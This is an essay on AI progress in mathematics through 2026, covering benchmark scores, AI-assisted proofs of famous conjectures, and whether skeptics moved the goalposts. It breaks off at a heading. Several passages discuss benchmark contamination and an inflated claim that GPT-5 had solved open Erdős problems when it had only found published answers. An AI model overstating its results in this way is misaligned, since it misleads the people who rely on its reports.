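Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%, at least once. Repeated runs helped less and less. Going from one run of GPT-5 to two added about 5 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs of every available model would solve less than 70% of the problems. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about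 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

The 10% was meant to be cautious, since Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it was far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the revision of June 2026, which corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, together 43% of the problems in those tiers. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI in October 2025 probably just contained errors.

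### Tier 4

Epoch AI created the fourth tier in spring 2025 because models were making progress on the first three. It offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve, and about 30 of them spent a weekend in Berkeley finishing the set. Ken Ono, a number theorist, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level question, and it found the answer in about ten minutes. The group eventually found ten questions that the model could not answer.

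Wolf reported in July 2025 that o4-mini led Tier 4 with 6.3%, or three problems out of 48, and that most leading models had solved none. o4-mini's score was low partly because the organisers paid for problems that it failed. The score is therefore weaker evidence about the general ability of 2025 models than it seems, but it is still a good baseline for later models, which the organisers did not use to select the problems.

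The people who wrote Tier 4 had reason to think it was hard. Bartosz Naskręcki told Research in Poland (2025) that his written solution ran to 13 dense pages, and that he didn't think any mathematician could solve all 50 problems. Epoch AI said some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades", as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In ten further runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem of Naskręcki's that no earlier model had solved. However, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

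In May 2026 the agent system described in *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of 48 problems. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them, but the system could use far more computing than a standard test allows. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

The revision makes the rise in scores look a little steeper than it was. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores went up across the board as a result. But the other 31 problems needed no change, and o4-mini solved at most three of them in 2025, or about a tenth. Faulty questions therefore can't explain most of the rise to 97.6%.

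Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions. *Thinking Machines*, a 2025 survey of the field, recounts the controversy over an early result by OpenAI's o3 model and adds that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

Two later comparisons are more reassuring than a verbal promise. Epoch AI withholds 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those (55%) than on the ones OpenAI could see (25%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access to the problems, but its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the revised tier in OpenAI's comparison. Astra may have had some advantage, but a leak does not explain why models from two companies did so well.

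Tao predicted "several years," but within 22 months a model had nearly finished a tier harder than the one he had described. Epoch AI hedged its prediction of "decades" and applied it to only some of the problems. Of those kept in the revision, Astra left at most one unsolved, 14 months after the first Tier 4 scores.

### The record

None of the statements below is an outright claim that machines could never do something. The months in the last column are the time from each statement to the result in the same row.

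| Date | Statement | Kind | Later result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues: the largest models do poorly on GSM8K | Report | GPT-4 scores 92%, Mar 2023 | 17 |
| 2021 | Best models score about 5% on MATH, per Skuse | Report | o1 scores 94.8%, 2024 | About 36 |
| Oct 2024 | Mirzadeh and colleagues: "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" | Report, with a hypothesis | Proofs for five of six new olympiad problems, Jul 2025 | 9 |
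| Nov 2024 | Tao: FrontierMath's hard problems will "resist AIs for several years" | Forecast | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4, Sep 2026 | 22 |
| Mar 2025 | Petrov and colleagues: "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" | Report, with an implied forecast | International gold-medal score, Jul 2025; 98% on the US olympiad, May 2026 | 4; 14 |
| Jul 2025 | Epoch AI: some Tier 4 problems may stay "unsolved by AI for decades" | Forecast | Astra solves all but one of the revised set, Sep 2026 | 14 |
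| Aug 2025 | Riehl: "I'll never trust an LLM" for a proof Riehl cannot verify | Value | No score can refute it | None |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI: less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach of current models | Report | Epoch AI finds errors in 43% of those problems, Jun 2026 | 8 |

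## What was said about AI on unsolved problems, and what happened?

The credibility of a claim that an AI has solved an open problem depends on how well the solution has been checked. How much of the work people did also matters, since a company can choose the problem, steer the search and pick the best of many attempts before anyone outside sees the result. The results of 2026 vary widely on both points, and mathematicians understand some of them better than others. Nobody can yet say how good the ideas in the most famous proof are.

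### From First Proof to the Jacobian conjecture

First Proof falls between tests and open problems, because its ten questions had already been solved but only their authors had seen the proofs. AI developers had about a week in February 2026 to submit answers. Google DeepMind reported that its Aletheia system had solved six of the ten, according to most of the experts it consulted, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first believed that an internal model had probably solved six as well, but withdrew one answer after outsiders examined it. The two systems overlapped on only three questions, so together they answered eight. OpenAI's staff gave the model no mathematical hints, but for some questions they chose the best of several attempts. The withdrawn answer shows that a wrong proof at this level can be hard to spot, even for the company whose model wrote it.

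In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In a suitably scaled square grid of n points, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found a way to produce arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. People checked the argument by reading it, and *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* calls the solution "clever".

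In August 2025, Riehl objected that olympiad questions are unlike research. The unit distance result came nine months later. It shows that this difference did not keep machines out of research for long, but it does not show that she was wrong about the difference.

The Jacobian conjecture was settled by July. It concerns maps in which each coordinate of the new point is a polynomial in the coordinates of the old one. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture was that, conversely, a constant nonzero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse.

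Someone using Anthropic's Fable model found a map in three dimensions that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case needs a separate argument. A reader can check the result by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no invertible map can do. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Of all the year's results, this one requires the least trust, because verifying it doesn't depend on a company, a panel or a long piece of software.

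### Which version of Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating them as continuous instead of tracking molecules. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A singularity has to form despite viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, which tends to smooth motion out.

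The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the prize question.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What the statement asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded space | None | A smooth start always leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
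| C | Unbounded space | A smooth force may act | Some flow breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | A smooth force may act | Some flow breaks down |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The paper describes a fluid that is at rest until a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the energy stays finite. The difficulty was to get the breakdown from the fluid's own motion, since an infinite force would break the flow trivially. The terms in the equations have to become enormous and still cancel so precisely that the force left over is smooth.

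Statements A and C can both be true, because a fluid might stay smooth forever when left alone and still break down under a carefully chosen force. The September proof answered the institute's question but left open whether an undisturbed fluid can break down. Many experts saw the precisely tuned force as a loophole in the problem's wording, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). Someone who had always meant the unforced problem could fairly say that AI had not yet met their criterion, but someone who had named the Millennium Prize Problem itself could not, because C and D had been part of it since 2000.

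According to OpenAI, the agents produced the argument, but its staff decided which problems they worked on and what information they were shown. Staff began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents, which were copies of the model working in parallel, received different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful findings between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

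The result surprised the people who ran the experiment. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying of the original list of problems, which included the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, "We didn't expect it to solve any". Brown knew far more about the model than any outside skeptic could, but his expectation proved wrong within a week.

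Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had by then spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI recognises that their result came first, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Buckmaster made no accusation, though he said that OpenAI had not answered when he asked about training. The dispute affects how much credit the model deserves for its ideas, but not whether the theorem is true.

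Tao (2026) called the Euler result of Alpöge and Buckmaster "a remarkable achievement" and traced its strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to build a solution by adding small, rapidly varying corrections one after another. The slower motion amplifies each correction exponentially until it takes over, just in time for the next one. Earlier versions of this method required a rougher force. The AI-assisted work made the force perfectly smooth, so in this case AI helped a promising human approach reach its goal.

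Mathematicians had confidence in OpenAI's proof from the first day because of the Lean check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged it the most important proof by an AI so far "by a significant margin", if it survived further scrutiny. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) stated that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute describes its prize procedure as "deliberately unhurried", and Faisal notes that the rules require publication and then two years of general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money.

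Buckmaster and Alpöge followed up on 20 November with a 79-page paper on the unforced equations. They argue that a flow can break down without any external force, in unbounded space and in the repeating box, which would make statements A and B false. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy as one of the expected paths to the result. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper needed more work to be properly written.

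Outsiders also could not fully check this proof. Its Lean code runs to about 600,000 lines but assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. By 21 November the authors had published only a cryptographic hash of that profile, a short fingerprint that will let others confirm later that nobody has altered the file. Lean had therefore verified that the breakdown follows if the profile exists, but the authors had not yet published the evidence that it does. The forced problem, statements C and D, does not depend on this proof and is settled. The companion result on the unforced Euler equations, which the pair wrote with Matei Coiculescu, has both a Lean version and a proof that people can read, and Tao ranked it as the best digested of the three results announced that day.

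### OpenAI's October release

On 26 October OpenAI published a large batch of AI-generated proofs. One settles the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the day after. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction, which people did not settle in three dimensions until 2025.

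Another proof in the batch settles half of the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The problem asks for a proof that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's models proved the first part and checked it by computer. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. The mass gap was still open in late November, so it would be premature to announce that AI had solved the Yang–Mills problem.

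In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) recounts downloading every Lean proof in the release and confirming that each was internally consistent, without understanding any of them. An interested outsider could never have refereed those papers in the traditional way. With Lean, one person with suitable software can rule out logical errors across a whole batch, but this check doesn't show whether the ideas are new or where they came from. The Yang–Mills committee could raise the question of credit because its members knew the earlier work.

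### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. The Riemann hypothesis is that the actual primes never stray too far from that prediction (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Hundreds of published results assume it is true. The exact statement concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The function equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that every other input where it equals zero has real part 1/2.

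Recent attempts by AI companies had given little sign that a proof was near. Anthropic published an unsuccessful attempt in August 2026. OpenAI put the hypothesis on its September list, then moved its agents to Navier–Stokes. On 20 November, less than three months after the list was drawn up, Alpöge released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude.

Alpöge had worked on the Lean code from early October to mid-November. He described the discovery as something he had done "working with Claude", and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It was therefore a collaboration between a professional mathematician and a machine, and the human contributed more than OpenAI describes for Navier–Stokes, though it is difficult to tell from outside how much more.

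The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded independent checks on the day of release. All 175,187 code files compiled without errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author could otherwise add an assumption that supplies the hard part of the proof. Two separately written checking programs accepted the whole proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three. The theorem they accepted covers both the original hypothesis and the matching statement for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions.

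Some of Sutherland's checks were still running that night. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, with the endorsement of the two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same result. The communities ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Two of the checking programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Yates points out that experts usually need months to verify a result of this importance.

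Alpöge's announcement said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long and gave this as his reason for releasing only code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge called the number a "joke" three days later and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. Forshaw still gave the larger figure on 4 December. Alpöge also said he had made the proof longer than necessary for fun, and suspected that most of it would turn out to be unneeded.

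Experts agree that the proof is correct, but they understand its ideas much less well. In outline, it puts an upper and a lower bound on one very large quantity. The biggest term appears in both bounds and cancels, leaving a limit on how far the primes can stray from the prediction. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. He ranked it as the least well understood of the three results. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until somebody works that out, nobody can tell whether the proof contains a major new idea or combines an extraordinary number of known ones in a new way.

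Yates compares the proof to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled expert observers in 2016. The comparison captures the surprise, but Go players could study the move on the board and see from the rest of the game that it was good, while number theorists first have to extract an argument from millions of lines of code. Some mathematicians doubt the value of proofs like this, but they are judging what proofs are for, and the theorem is still proved.

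Work on understanding the proof began at once, and AI did much of it. No one could read the written argument at first, but within ten days a specialist could at least begin to. McBurnett lists a version by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic that needs only about 300,000 lines of Lean. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation of the original proof, and followed it with a 45-page outline of the shorter one. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that states which steps are still taken on trust.

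Alessandro Masullo's rival proof, which ran to 940 pages and was written without AI, became news on the same day as Alpöge's. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumed what it set out to prove. Masullo's proof failed even though people could read it, and nobody had read Alpöge's when it passed. Readability and correctness had always seemed to go together in mathematics because reading was the only way to check a proof.

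### Litt's "obviously not"

In July 2025, days after AI models reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reprinted a comment by Daniel Litt. Litt called the result "obviously immensely impressive," then asked, "Is an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon?" and answered, "Obviously not." Alpöge released his proof sixteen months later.

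Litt was asking what an olympiad medal had shown about the future, so much depends on the word "clearly". A later proof would refute his sentence as written only if the evidence of July 2025 had already made that proof plainly foreseeable. Later events suggest that it had not. More than a year afterwards, OpenAI's own researchers had a much stronger model and still did not expect to solve any Millennium Prize Problem.

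Many readers probably took the remark to mean that no such proof was coming soon, which was false if "soon" includes the next sixteen months. But Litt gave neither a time frame nor a probability. Suppose that in July 2025 one person had put the chance of an AI proof by the end of 2026 at 1%, and another at 20%. The proof would be strong evidence for the second person's judgment over the first's, by a factor of 20. Both could have answered "obviously not" to Litt's question, so we can't tell from the remark which estimate was closer to Litt's own.

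Litt's reasons can be checked more directly. One was that Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. That is true of people, but it was a poor guide to how long machines would need. The Navier–Stokes proof took less than four days, although thousands of agents worked on it in parallel, and the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks.

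Litt also listed likely obstacles to "high-quality autonomous math research", including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. None of these stopped a machine from finding major proofs in 2026 with some human direction, but the results do not show which obstacles developers removed and which they got around. The Riemann proof does not clearly test whether AI can work autonomously, because a number theorist worked on it throughout. Navier–Stokes is a better test, although people still chose the problem and redirected the effort partway through.

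At the time, Litt wrote "I don't claim to know for sure" about the obstacles, and added that some or all of them might be solved soon or might already have been solved. People can quote his "obviously not" as a claim that machines could never do it only by leaving those sentences out. But his comment also advised caution about reading too much into recent progress, and readers who took that as a reason to expect a long wait were badly misled. A firmer prediction, such as "no AI will help prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027", would have been easier to check, and would have been proved wrong six weeks before its deadline.

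## Did skeptics change their criteria, and when is that justified?

A week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complained of a "neverending shell game" in which a skeptic says that of course AI can now solve Millennium Prize Problems, that no one ever denied it, and that the time to reconsider will come when AI does some further thing. Aaronson adds the skeptic's unspoken thoughts in brackets, including "I did deny it". The accusation holds only if that is true of the skeptic. If only other people denied it, the skeptic is wrong about the history but has not moved any goalposts.

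### The same-person test

Showing that a skeptic moved the goalposts requires dated statements from the same person before and after a result, and the earlier statement must set a criterion for mathematical ability. "AI cannot yet solve open problems" only describes what AI can currently do, and someone can say it without believing that solving one would prove much.

Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium Prize Problems. This is quite believable, but it is a memory of what a group would have said, and it doesn't show that any particular colleague changed criteria. Showing that would require a record of what that colleague said at the time.

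A group's demands are a poor guide to whether skeptics changed their criteria, because they can rise without anyone changing their mind. If one skeptic names chess as the test and another names the olympiad, the group's demands rise once AI succeeds at chess. Reporting can strengthen the impression that skeptics changed their criteria. After each result, the people whose criterion was met no longer object, so a reporter looking for a dissenting voice will find someone who had wanted something harder all along.

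### Litt and Knuth

Daniel Litt's case is unusually well documented because in March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to produce papers on their own, at a cost comparable to that of human experts, that matched the best few published in 2025. He gave 3:1 odds, risking three times what he could win, which makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of losing below 25%.

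In February 2026 Litt wrote "I now expect to lose this bet", in a statement excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. His estimated chance of losing had therefore risen from under a quarter to over a half in less than a year, while the terms of the bet stayed the same. He judges whether a paper is good enough, so he could easily have protected himself by applying a stricter standard. Instead he admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and said the error had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. That fairly describes his "obviously not" of July 2025, which came with careful qualifications that few readers will have remembered.

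Litt also raised harder questions, such as whether a model could invent the notion of a scheme, a basic object of modern algebraic geometry. Although a hostile reader could call this the next goalpost, he raised these questions while conceding the bet, and alongside them he asked "Could I? Could you?" He also wrote that a model can be useful without meeting so high a standard.

Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, changed his verdict too. In a discussion of his paper *Claude's Cycles*, a commenter recalls an exchange about GPT-4 in which Knuth said he would leave such research to others and work on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy". In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (reprinted in Willison, 2026). Another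 commenter objected that Claude had only found example solutions, which Knuth then generalised and proved by hand. This objection affects how much credit Claude deserves, but Knuth did not change his criteria, because he had set none in the earlier exchange.

### Buzzard before and after the Riemann proof

Kevin Buzzard stated a criterion in 2025, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, written after that summer's olympiad. He recalled that chess computers kept improving until one beat Kasparov, and said that at that moment "something interesting has happened". In his view, mathematics had not yet had its equivalent, which would be a computer producing "a proof of a theorem that no human can prove". He also applied a lower bar, saying that none of these systems had ever produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know.

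The article contains a possible counterexample to Buzzard's "no". Marc Lackenby, a topologist at Oxford, had worked with DeepMind on a link between two areas of his subject. The team's first conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity that the AI had detected but the team had dismissed as noise. But Buzzard was responding to praise for OpenAI's o4-mini, and Lackenby's project used a more specialised system. Buzzard's answer was reasonable as a report on chatbots in 2025.

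The unit distance result met the lower standard in May 2026. The higher one can't be applied as worded, because nobody can know that no human could ever prove a given theorem. If it means a theorem that people had tried hard and failed to prove, the Riemann hypothesis qualifies, although Alpöge worked on that proof with the AI.

Buzzard did not withdraw his 2025 criterion, a proof, when he said in November 2026 that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett quotes him. He took for granted that the theorem is true and described what mathematicians still lack, although an uncharitable critic could say that he wanted an explanation once he had the proof he had asked for. He would fail the same-person test if he said that the Riemann proof was not a Deep Blue moment because nobody understands it, since he did not require understanding when he made the comparison with chess.

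Other people declared that the moment had come. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, a mathematician called the Navier–Stokes proof a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment. Yates, who wrote the Live Science article, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans at mathematics. Buzzard made neither judgment, so they don't count for or against him.

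### Marcus before and after the unit distance result

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the critic whom enthusiasts most often accuse of moving the goalposts. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* reports that he published lists of mistakes made by early GPT models, and that later models no longer made most of them. Marcus agreed in 2022 that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly, but he saw no reason to think that this had solved the "underlying problem".

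Four years later, the day after the unit distance announcement, Marcus called the result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, then listed what nobody outside OpenAI knew. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the model, how well the model did on other tests, or what it cost to run. It also had not said how many other attempts had failed, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Marcus concluded that nobody knew what the result meant in the real world.

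Marcus did not change his criteria. In 2022 he already held that better scores on particular examples would not settle whether the models worked the way he thought intelligence must work, and in 2026 he applied the same standard to a much harder example.

He still has to answer a different objection. If a model's mistakes are evidence of an underlying problem, its successes must be evidence against one. Suppose a model with the problem would pass some test 30% of the time, a model without it would pass 90% of the time, and a critic starts out undecided. A failure raises the probability of the problem to 87.5%, since 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. A pass lowers it to 25%. The numbers are invented, but with any numbers, if failures raise the probability, passes must lower it. A critic can reasonably call one theorem weak evidence, but counting failures while giving successes no weight at all is an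 error of reasoning, even if the critic's criterion never changes.

One success is enough to refute "no AI can settle a famous conjecture", however many attempts failed, so his missing denominator doesn't matter for that claim. It does matter for "AI can usually settle the conjectures people give it", because estimating a success rate requires counting the failures too.

Other accusations against Marcus get lumped together with moving goalposts. The title of the forum post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes a mistake about present systems, not a change of criterion. Below the post, a commenter jokingly attributed to him the claim that AI has solved "only 5 out of 6" Millennium Prize Problems and that deep learning has hit a wall again. Marcus never said this. A critic working from memory could easily include it in his record, which is another reason to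 require dated quotations.

### The demand for understanding is older than these systems

Since the proofs of autumn 2026, many mathematicians have said that they want understanding. Mathematicians were already arguing about this criterion fifty years ago, though it sounds like a new one adopted in a hurry.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, too many for a person to check by hand, and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey such a proof, and that accepting it meant allowing something like an experiment in mathematics. Some mathematicians believed the theorem but were disappointed to learn so little from the proof about why four colours suffice.

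William Thurston discussed that controversy in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it came from a wish to understand the proof as well as to know the result, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "What we are producing is human understanding". Thurston wrote that measuring progress in theorems was a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. He was writing decades before today's chatbots, so he did not emphasize understanding in order to deny them credit.

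This rules out the idea that mathematicians invented the demand in response to AI, but some who now make it may still have changed their criteria. Collas concedes that the profession has long been funded as if theorems were its product. Prizes and jobs went largely to whoever proved something first, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered its million dollars for solutions without requiring that they be illuminating. An enthusiast can fairly reply that mathematicians judged one another by theorems for as long as only people could prove them. The best defence is that mathematicians always wanted understanding, and a proof used to be good evidence of it because a person could hardly find one without it. That evidence became unreliable when machines could produce proofs that nobody had read.

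Self-interest is certainly present as well. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that many recent statements conflate this fear with the question of what research is for. This fear is a good reason to examine the statements closely, but it can't show that they are wrong, because a frightened person can still give a sound argument.

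### Enthusiasts and the Erdős problems

Enthusiasts move the goalposts when they lower the standard for success to count a result that falls short of what they had promised. The best-known possible example is from October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others, according to *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* (Ha, 2025).

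The website that tracks Erdős's problems had listed these as open, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post.

By the same-person test, Weil's claim was false but did not move the goalposts. He said the model had met the ordinary criterion of solving a problem nobody had solved, and it had not. He would have moved the goalposts if he had then said that solving a problem should mean no more than finding a forgotten paper. Finding such papers is still useful, because it saves people from working on questions that someone has already answered.

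Mathematicians soon recorded the two achievements separately. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports that in January 2026 Tao listed eight Erdős problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself, and six more on which it had found earlier research and built on it.

OpenAI also changed how it announced results. It published the unit distance disproof in May 2026 with remarks by outside mathematicians, including Bloom, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes. *The Verification Problem (On OpenAI's Erdős Disproof)* argues that the two announcements differ because mathematicians had verified the second, not because the model had become smarter. It is right about verification but understates the model's progress. Checking could not have made the October claim true, because GPT-5 had retrieved existing answers, whereas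 its successor produced a new one in May.

### Good reasons to change a criterion

Judging by these statements, none of the four skeptics above moved the goalposts. Others surely have, but changing a criterion is a fault only if there is no better reason for it than the machine's success. Four kinds of reason for changing a criterion come up repeatedly in disputes about AI and mathematics.

**Contamination.** If a model has seen some of a test's answers in training, its score overstates its ability. Suppose it gets every leaked problem right and solves a share p of the rest. If a share c of the test has leaked, its score is c + (1 − c)p. A model that scores 70% on a test of which 40% has leaked therefore solves only half of the problems that are new to it. Critics who find contamination should retest the model on new problems, not conclude that it has no ability. If it does equally well on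 those, as the best models have on new olympiads, the objection no longer applies.

The October 2025 episode showed that open problems are immune to contamination only if they really are open, because an existing solution could leak. Searching the literature for a solution to a research problem therefore serves the same purpose as checking the training data for a benchmark's answers.

Changing criteria can be justified when the old test had weak **construct validity**, meaning that it was a poor measure of the ability it was said to measure. Tests designed for people often assume that someone who has one skill also has another. Chess was a poor test of general intelligence for this reason, and contest problems may be a poor test of research ability. A critic who raises this objection after a machine has passed should be able to name something else the machine would do if it had the real ability,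 but doesn't. *GSM-Symbolic* ran this kind of check by making small changes to school math problems, such as adding an irrelevant detail about kiwis that anyone who understood the original question would have ignored.

Commercial pressure can weaken a test that used to be valid. Collas cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and adds that the companies optimising mathematical results also sell the systems that produce them. This justifies some distrust of any single headline, but less distrust of results on many different problems, since a company can't easily train for a theorem that nobody knows how to prove.

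**Undisclosed human help.** A claim that AI did something alone can be revised if people turn out to have done part of it. In a passage Marcus published, the writer Cal Newport noted that mathematicians had picked the unit distance counterexample out of a long transcript and rewritten it as a shorter proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten more long-open problems, and Collas complains that its manuscripts acknowledge human help without naming any helpers. To judge how much the model did, readers need to know who chose the problem, who steered the search and who repaired the argument.

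A machine that worked with a collaborator should get a share of the credit, as a human coauthor would. Skeptics cannot fairly object that it lacked autonomy if their original criterion never mentioned autonomy. Litt's bet with Besiroglu did, so Litt may hold him to that condition.

OpenAI said that each of the ten August results cost less than $2,000 in computing, at the list price of another of its models. Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried only those ten, each success cost at most $2,000. If it tried a hundred and spent as much on each failure, each success cost up to $20,000, which is still modest for a problem that had seen no progress in a decade. Collas would also include the cost of developing the model, which he puts at $200–500 million per version, although the same model is used for millions of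 other purposes.

Cost is a good reason to revise a claim about what AI will replace or who can afford to use it, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine can prove a theorem. Someone who said a machine couldn't prove one can't defend that claim by pointing out that the machine is expensive to run.

### A rule for fair revision

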